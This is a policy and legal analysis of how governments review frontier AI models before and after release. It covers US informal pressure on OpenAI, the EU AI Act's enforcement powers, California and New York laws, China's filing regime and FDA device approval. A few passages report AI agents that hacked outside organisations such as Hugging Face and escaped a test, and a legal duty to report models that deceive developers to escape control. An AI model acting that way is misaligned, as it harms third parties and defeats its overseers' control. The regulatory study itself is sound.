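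Only indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI felt threatened. It described its decision as voluntary, and it may have calculated that waiting two weeks would bring a quicker and safer launch. But it also gave up a planned public launch and accepted terms it disliked. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* observed that AI companies still had Anthropic's experience in mind and needed to keep the government happy. The law firm HSF Kramer, in Mondaq's *License To Model*, also told businesses that the threat of export controls backed the "voluntary" framework.

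Nobody has reported that an official mentioned a penalty to OpenAI in June. The clearest reference to consequences came on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, testified to Congress. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if a company did not follow the process in the June executive order.

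Kessler spoke five days after GPT-5.6 reached the public, so his remark cannot have influenced OpenAI's decision. But it suggests how his bureau understood its position, and it matters more for later models. The executive order says its review is voluntary, yet Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told Congress what could happen to a company that did not take part. A developer that received a request after 14 July could quote him in court. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler expected public rules for the whole industry. Such rules would make it easier to tell an ordinary warning about the law from a threat.

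If the law on coerced speech applied, the factors together might have persuaded a judge to let a lawsuit by OpenAI go forward, as the NRA's did. OpenAI would probably have needed better evidence about Lutnick's call to win.

### Is releasing a model speech?

In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, officials targeted books and a political group because of what they expressed. The White House was worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer networks, and nobody has suggested that it objected to the views in the model's output. OpenAI could rely on these cases only if a court accepted that releasing a model is a form of speech.

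Courts have treated computer code as speech only in narrow circumstances, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. In the best-known example, from the 1990s, government rules required Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional. But the court withdrew the panel's opinion for a rehearing, the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing was over, and the case never produced a final appellate ruling.

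Bernstein wanted other people to read his program, whereas GPT-5.6's customers never see its code and pay for the work it does. A court could easily treat the launch as the sale of a powerful service, in which case the *Vullo* factors would not apply. OpenAI could still argue that no statute supported the government's demand, but a judge might find that an informal request is not a final decision that a court can review.

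The encryption request is closer to Bernstein's case, because mathematicians share their work by publishing it. An order not to publish a proof would raise an obvious free-speech problem. But the NSA reportedly asked the companies to limit their research, and the companies say they are withholding their methods as a precaution. A court would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects the research as well as the publication.

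### Why companies that comply seldom sue

OpenAI had little to gain from going to court. A judge would probably have taken longer than 13 days to rule, and Lutnick could have sent an export-control letter in the meantime. OpenAI would also need the goodwill of the same officials for its next model a few months later. Once it had publicly described its decision as cooperation, it would have struggled to prove that the government had forced the decision.

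The Supreme Court recognised a similar problem in *Bantam Books*. A distributor that loses a few titles has too little at stake to sue, so the Court allowed the publishers to bring the case. It reasoned that violations would otherwise too often go without a remedy.

An AI developer's customers are in a weaker position than those publishers. Suppose a security company wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June but was not among the 20 approved partners. Under *Murthy*, it would have to show that the government, not OpenAI, had kept it out. Altman's statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch would help. But OpenAI also said in its announcement that it was phasing the release because tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, so the government could argue that OpenAI had used its own judgement.

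Proof that an official had struck the company's name from a list would be much stronger. If it exists, it is probably in the messages the government is withholding. The company would also have to persuade a judge that officials were likely to exclude it again, because by 9 July it could have used the model anyway.

A lawsuit would have forced the government to state its reasons and produce documents. Without one, the public doesn't know which customers officials turned down, what CAISI found in its extra tests or what persuaded officials to stop objecting. Altman said OpenAI made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune, but outsiders cannot tell which ones the government asked for.

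### The case for asking

Governments can solve a problem faster with a request than with an order. GPT-5.6 reached the public within two weeks, and no customer lost a model it already relied on, whereas Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Altman said afterwards that he "thought it was a very productive process". He had good reason to be polite to officials who would see his next model, but if the talks led to better safeguards, they served the purpose of a safety review.

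The encryption findings are an even stronger argument for informality. Because the companies reported the weaknesses privately, the government could prepare its public warning of 2 December before attackers learned of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also brought forward their own move to newer encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. A dispute in open court could have revealed too much about the weaknesses before the warning was ready. Even in *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court accepted that officials may sometimes consult a business privately to help it obey the law.

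Even quick requests can slow an industry if nobody can predict the next one. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that companies would deliberately delay new models. Delay also improves security less if rivals already have similar tools, and Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity.

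Officials could put a request on record without slowing it much. An official could send an email that names the responsible office, the reason for the request and the date it expires, then publish the email after the model's release with sensitive details removed. In August, the five US senators who wrote to the administration asked what protections companies had when officials restricted a model, including whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal.

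## Binding duties without prior approval in the European Union and US states

The European Union already gives AI developers much of what the senators asked about, including a hearing before any fine and an appeal to a court. Its AI Act puts binding duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, but does not require them to get permission before releasing one. California and New York have passed shorter laws that also impose duties without requiring prior approval. In all three places, a developer can break the law by ignoring a risk or failing to report an accident.

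### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, so the European rules cover more models.

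*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A notice may therefore be due before training ends. *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is early because companies reserve computing power well before a large training run. The developer can argue in its notice that the model is exceptionally safe for its size. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply, but the developer can still release the model. The Commission can also designate other models using different criteria, and it must publish a list of all models subject to the extra duties.

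Under RGPD's copy of *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that run it against attack.

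The Commission has published a template for the incident reports. To encourage candour, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The developer runs the tests and judges the results itself. Article 55 sets no passing score and does not require the Commission's consent. This was a deliberate choice, because the same Act requires an outside assessment before sale for some high-risk AI systems, which are finished products rather than models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from July, makes the AI Office responsible for those assessments when a company builds the product on its own model. But it postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later and leaves the duties on models in Articles 52 and 55 unchanged.

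### What the Commission can do afterwards

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission now has four main powers:

1. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
2. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts.
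3. *Article 93* lets it request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
4. *Article 101* lets it fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or refuses one of these requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 requests have a different force from those Washington made to OpenAI, because a developer that ignores one can face a fine that the law sets out in advance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. It also gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but the current Article 101 has the same 3% maximum for every violation.

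The Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore try to act quickly in an emergency, although a court would probably still expect evidence.

A developer can also offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission must do this through a formal decision, unlike the US Commerce Department, which made a private bargain with Anthropic in June.

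The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

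### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some questions concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

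Each document was titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates a finished AI system, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But for models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, so a developer would be unwise to assume from the title that answering is optional.

By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. To the extent that OpenAI's agents ran on unreleased models when they broke into Hugging Face, the company could argue that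 the Act did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a laboratory experiment. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the Act would be weakest in the period when a pre-release review would take place.

The Commission's record of enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests that penalties will be slow. The duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened cases within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. In July 2026, almost three years after the duties began, the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million (Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, 2026). A frontier model would have had several successors in that time.

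Staff are also scarce. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission must also consider the American government's reaction. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July. Most leading AI developers are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could easily become a trade dispute.

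### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and can leave developers unsure what counts as enough testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains this in detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties in Article 55 whether or not they sign.

A company that signs the chapter on safety and security gives the AI Office three kinds of document:

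1. A framework explains how the company assesses risks and which results would make it add safeguards or hold back a model. The company must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and share it within five business days after that.
2. A model report describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It is due by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days later if it first provides an interim report.
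3. An incident report is due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days after a death, and 15 days after other serious harm.

A developer that learns on 1 March that a planned training run will pass the threshold must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that date, it must finish its framework by 12 April. If it releases the model on 1 October, the model report is due that day, or by 22 October if it submits an interim version first. The AI Office might then read the report, send questions and decide to run its own tests. Customers can use the model throughout, unless the developer withdraws it or the Commission intervenes.

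Developers that sign the Code promise not to release a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable under their own frameworks. The Commission can challenge that judgement later.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Soares. Meta did not sign, so it may use its own methods but must satisfy the Commission that they are "alternative adequate means of compliance". Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests and provide more detail. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

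These are strong incentives to sign, but the July amendments made the Code more clearly voluntary by removing the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission must still assess whether the Code covers the legal duties and publish its conclusion.

Most of the material a signatory submits to the AI Office stays confidential. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

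### Europe's access to Mythos

In April 2026, four months before its new powers began, the Commission could ask for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos but had no right to demand it. Anthropic had announced that the model had far-reaching hacking abilities, and had given a preview to a small group of mainly American companies. The Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI voluntarily shared its own cybersecurity model. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, that once enforcement began in August the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed".

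On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join its early-access programme, Project Glasswing. The Commission confirmed only that it had held productive meetings with Anthropic about possible access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026). Eleven days later the US government imposed its export controls. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had still not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

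In June, the EU had an offer for ENISA that depended entirely on Anthropic's consent, but no working agreement that gave the Commission the model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, effectively confirmed this when she said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August, as the journalist Pisonero Hernández reported.

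Even the August powers fit the Mythos case imperfectly. Article 92 gives the AI Office access to a model to evaluate it, while Project Glasswing gives organisations access to find and repair flaws in software. Anthropic might also argue that a model it offers to nobody in Europe is not on the European market. If the US government forbids an export, a developer that obeys the Commission risks prosecution at home. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent violations, so a company might avoid one if a US order prevented it from complying, but the Commission would still not have the model.

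### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

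Unlike the White House accord, SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that departs from its safety framework. Because each developer writes its own framework, a cautious company can have stricter legal duties than a careless one.

The duty to report incidents mostly covers those that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might not have to be reported.

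New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would still have left the release decision to the developer until the Attorney General went to court. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, brought the law much closer to California's, and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

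| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
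| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The state penalties are small for a large developer. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the European Union, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The public reports may have more effect, because customers, journalists and rival researchers can compare a company's promises with its conduct without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

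### Appeals, complaints and the release date

A developer in Europe knows which authority it is dealing with and how to challenge that authority's decisions. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules that, according to Patašiūtė and colleagues, cover access to the case file and time limits for fines. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the court can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

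A developer might want to challenge a request to withdraw a model without waiting for a fine. European courts generally look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name, and disobeying an Article 93 request can lead to a penalty. The developer would therefore have a good argument for immediate review, much like the peat companies in *Hawkes*.

People outside the industry have fewer ways to seek enforcement. According to Help Net Security, the Commission's general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission says that a business that builds a product on someone else's model can complain under Article 89. Employees can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. A hospital that fears an attack but has no commercial link to the developer cannot use either route. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only the Attorney General can sue over violations.

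The larger gap is that developers can release a model without a decision by any public authority. If an alarming model report reaches the AI Office on release day, attackers may already have access to the model. A recall would come too late for open weights that people had already downloaded, and even a large fine two years later would not undo the damage.

Requiring approval would close that gap but have considerable drawbacks. The Commission's enforcement team has 38 people, so reviews could delay every large model sold in Europe, and developers might release their models elsewhere first. A more modest rule would require developers to submit the full model report a month before release, which would give officials time to object without giving them a veto.

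The Commission can already do some of this, because it may learn of a model while the developer is still training it. Article 92 lets the AI Office start a dialogue about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access. But the developer can release the model on the planned date even if that dialogue is unfinished.

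## China's filing requirement before public release

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public normally has to wait until officials have tested it. This requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023 and which remain the main rules on the subject. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comprehensive AI law has been in the State Council's plans since 2023 but has not passed.

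Article 17 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

### Which services must file

The Measures do not define "public opinion properties". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) says that in practice the filing requirement applies to every public-facing AI service in China, including image generators and APIs open to users, wherever the developer is based.

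A company that fine-tunes a model or runs one on its own servers needs a full filing, while an application that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration with the local office. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a consultancy guide for foreign companies, adds that tools only for employees need neither. That fits Article 2, which excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

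By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had registered, according to a Chinese-language notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2024 were 302 and 105, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The 2026 notice gives no figure for refusals.

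### From the provincial office to a filing number

An official guide for companies in the southern city of Guangzhou, Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the full filing in six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents.
3. It assesses its own service and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
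5. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service passes, the office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing. If it fails, the company changes the documents or the model in line with the office's feedback and resubmits.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. It gives a successful applicant a filing number, and an unsuccessful one has to file again.

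The documents include a security assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also supply two test accounts, one with its additional content filters and one without. The unfiltered account lets testers see how the model itself behaves. CAISI's testers in the United States similarly ask for models with reduced safeguards.

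According to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, the review usually takes two to five months for a model the company developed itself and two to three months for a deployment of an existing model. Developers can't apply until the model is finished, so a company that finished its own model on 1 March could expect to launch it between May and August. By then, a competitor abroad might have released a newer model.

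The CAC publishes successful filings in batches as Word documents, so there is no single register to search online. Each entry gives little more than the service's name, company, purpose and filing number. The regulator keeps the test results private. Providers must prominently display the model's name and filing number in their products, so users can at least check that a service has been through the process.

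### Question banks and pass marks

China publishes its test standard, in contrast to the unpublished American framework. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard rather than a compulsory one, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these figures:

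| What the tester checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

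The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a company cannot pass with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A model that refused 16 of 300 such questions would fail.

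An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven harm to other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

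No category covers the abilities that worry American and British testers most, such as finding software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. Some dangerous answers would still count against a model, since a tester could mark bomb-making instructions as a threat to national security or to someone's health. But the standard doesn't measure how much a model would help a skilled attacker, or what it could do as an agent with access to a computer.

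The pass mark is also far too lenient for that purpose. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for biased remarks but not for nerve-agent recipes.

### A filing that works like a licence

Chinese administrative law distinguishes a filing (*bei'an*), which puts information on record with an authority, from a licence (*xuke*), which an authority grants after examining an application to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, a ministry cannot create a new kind of licence through its own rules. The Interim Measures are ministerial rules, and Article 23 requires a licence only where a law or a State Council regulation already requires one.

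On paper, the filing duty is even weaker. Article 17 refers providers to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. Article 24 of that rule, which the Guangzhou government quotes, gives a provider ten working days to file after its service starts. Read alone, this resembles Europe's duty to notify, since a company could launch before filing.

The system works very differently in practice. Pi and colleagues call it "pre-market approval" and report that a company without a filing may be unable to launch, or may face a forced takedown or a fine. They also point out that the large-model procedure, with its offline consultations and repeated testing, has no explicit legal basis. Official sources also loosely describe filing as approval. The Guangzhou guide uses *shenpi*, the ordinary word for examination and approval, and the state newspaper China Daily headlined its report on a ministry's successful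 filing *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026).

App stores help enforce the requirement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps connected to ChatGPT because they lacked permits it thought they needed. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), quotes the store's explanation, which relied on earlier rules about synthetic media. Some stores now require an algorithm filing number before listing a new app. In 2025 the CAC also ran a national campaign targeting unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review by lawyers.

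Apple's experience is the clearest evidence that companies wait for the regulator. By June 2025, its applications with the Chinese company Alibaba had stalled at the CAC because of tensions between China and the United States, according to Financial Times sources cited in The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*. The CAC announced only in July 2026 that it had registered Apple's AI service for iPhones, according to Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026). Apple may have changed its application in the meantime, since the final version also used models from Baidu. But a company that only had to notify the regulator could have launched a year earlier.

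*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, describes a disagreement among China specialists over whether the filing is simple registration or de facto licensing. The growth of the register shows that applicants can get approval, and "registration" is a fair description for a small application that uses a filed model. For a company launching its own chatbot, the evidence for de facto licensing is much stronger.

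### Refusal and delay

Whether the requirement is legally a filing or a licence matters most to a company that fails the review. If it were a licence, the Administrative Licensing Law would normally give the regulator 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of ten more, not counting time spent on technical testing. The regulator would have to put any refusal in writing, give its reasons, and tell the company of its right to seek administrative review or go to court.

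The Interim Measures set no deadline, do not require reasons and provide no appeal. The Guangzhou government promises in its guide that the provincial office will tell companies that fail at its stage what to change. For companies that fail in Beijing, the guide mentions no feedback, only the need to file again.

A company could still try an ordinary administrative lawsuit, arguing that the refusal keeps it off the market. The regulator could answer that the refusal isn't final, because the company is free to resubmit. A delay in deciding an application would be even harder to challenge without a deadline. The company would also depend on the same officials for its next product, a problem that discouraged OpenAI from fighting the US government over GPT-5.6.

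If the Financial Times sources were right about Apple, the lack of a deadline let the government use a content review as leverage in a trade dispute. Published pass marks do little to prevent this, because a company can meet all of them and still not receive a filing number.

### Open weights, updates and business customers

The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention open weights. Publishing a model for download is not obviously providing a service to the public, so the text does not clearly require a Chinese developer to file first. The duty begins when the developer, or anyone else, uses the model to run a chatbot for people in China. This fits the aim of controlling what Chinese users read, but it leaves out open-weight releases, which, unlike a chatbot service, cannot be withdrawn.

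The filing requirement also has a gap for new versions of a filed model. Qian found that the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one "DeepSeek" entry and later updates generally don't appear. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, among more than 1,200 services.

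A developer could therefore file a modest model and later offer a far more capable one under the same name. This would matter little if the later model handled political topics as carefully as the first, but it matters a great deal for hacking ability, which can rise sharply from one version to the next. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that American and British testers assessed in the summer of 2026, belongs to a family that was already in the register.

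The rules partly cover services for businesses. A model that a bank uses only internally is exempt, as are military research and products sold only abroad. But under the Measures, a company that supplies a model through an API is a provider, and the separate algorithm filing has a category for firms that give other businesses technical support. Coverage depends on whether the public eventually uses the service, so a dangerous model that the public never uses can stay outside the system.

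### Why China reviews models this way

Chinese officials present the filing as a way to promote AI as well as control it. The regulator's notice states that the filing's purpose is the innovative development and orderly use of generative AI, and Article 3 of the Measures calls for equal emphasis on development and security. Some local governments pay companies to complete the process. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues.

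The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the system grew out of concern that recommendation algorithms could manipulate public opinion without anyone being accountable. Pi and her co-authors, one of whom works at Zhejiang University, argue that it also helps regulators learn who is building what, gain technical experience, and add duties without creating a new institution. Regulators have already used the system for AI-generated images and for labelling, and the latest batch of filings includes a service that imitates a human companion.

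Critics focus on censorship. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a translation of the 2024 draft standard, describes the standard as mainly a means of preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Carnegie Endowment (2023) also calls information control a central goal of China's AI rules, but notes that they restrict price discrimination and protect workers scheduled by algorithms. The list of 31 risks supports both descriptions. Many of its entries could appear in a European consumer law, but political content comes first and requires the most keywords.

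How thoroughly officials check the filings is also in doubt. Pi and colleagues could not determine whether regulators have the capacity to verify such detailed submissions. CSET questions whether the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### Duties on severe risks

China has begun to address more serious AI accidents, mostly through measures other than the filing requirement. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports AI development and calls for ethical rules and for monitoring and assessing risks. Guidelines from September 2025 sort AI emergencies into four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the guidelines the country's first attempt at a structured emergency plan for generative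 AI.

Under the guidelines, providers should immediately report some serious incidents to the authorities, for example if they affect more than 10,000 users or happen five times within 24 hours. Mondaq's examples are large data leaks and grave violations of socialist core values, so even the emergency rules are partly about controlling content. A draft from August 2025 comes closer to addressing frontier risk. It would require outside experts to conduct a second ethics review of research on certain AI systems, including highly autonomous decision-making systems and systems that can steer public opinion.

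None of these measures requires a test of hacking or weapons abilities before release, though some Chinese experts want such tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The recommendations are not binding, and the contributors do not speak for the government.

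The CAC could add a capability test to its existing review fairly easily, since it already has test accounts, a two-stage process and the power to withhold a filing number. It would also have to require a new filing when a model's capabilities increase sharply, and extend the filing requirement to developers who publish weights without running a service.

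## Medical devices as a model of formal approval and informal advice

Under China's filing system, regulators can keep a chatbot off the market with no deadline for a decision, no stated reasons and no appeal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar power over medical devices, but the statute that grants this power also sets rules for using it. Under the same statute, the FDA gives device makers informal advice that they can ignore.

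Writers on AI licensing often cite the agency. Mark and Scher like its staged process for drugs because regulators stay in touch with a company from early research until after the product is on sale, which makes surprises less likely. Devices are a closer match for AI than drugs because engineers keep revising a device after approval.

Until 1976 new medical devices needed no federal approval. Congress changed this after several devices failed, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The best known was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s. A House report linked it to 16 deaths. The new law sorted devices into three classes. Bandages are in Class I and powered wheelchairs are in Class II. The strictest review applies only to Class III, which covers devices that sustain life or could cause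 serious injury, such as replacement heart valves.

### Premarket approval

A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The maker must give the FDA every study it knows of, favourable or not, along with the proposed label and a full account of the device's parts and manufacture. Under section 360e of the U.S. Code, the agency must refuse approval unless the maker shows a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective when used as the label describes.

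An approved device can still be dangerous, because the FDA weighs probable benefits against probable risks. Under a related humanitarian procedure, it allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide. Slides from the FDA show a 15-day check that the application is complete, followed by the full review. If the maker asks for a meeting, officials must meet with it by day 100, after giving it a written list of the problems found so far. The agency generally consults a panel of outside experts on the first device of its kind, according to FDA's *PMA Review Process*. Its own target for a decision is then 320 days.

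Decisions have often taken longer than 180 days. Drugwatch's *Premarket Approval* gives averages of 432 days in 2013 and 262 in 2014. These figures are old, and makers may have caused some of the delay, since submitting major new data can extend a review by up to 180 days. Under the statute, a device is not automatically approved when the FDA misses its deadline, so the maker has to keep waiting.

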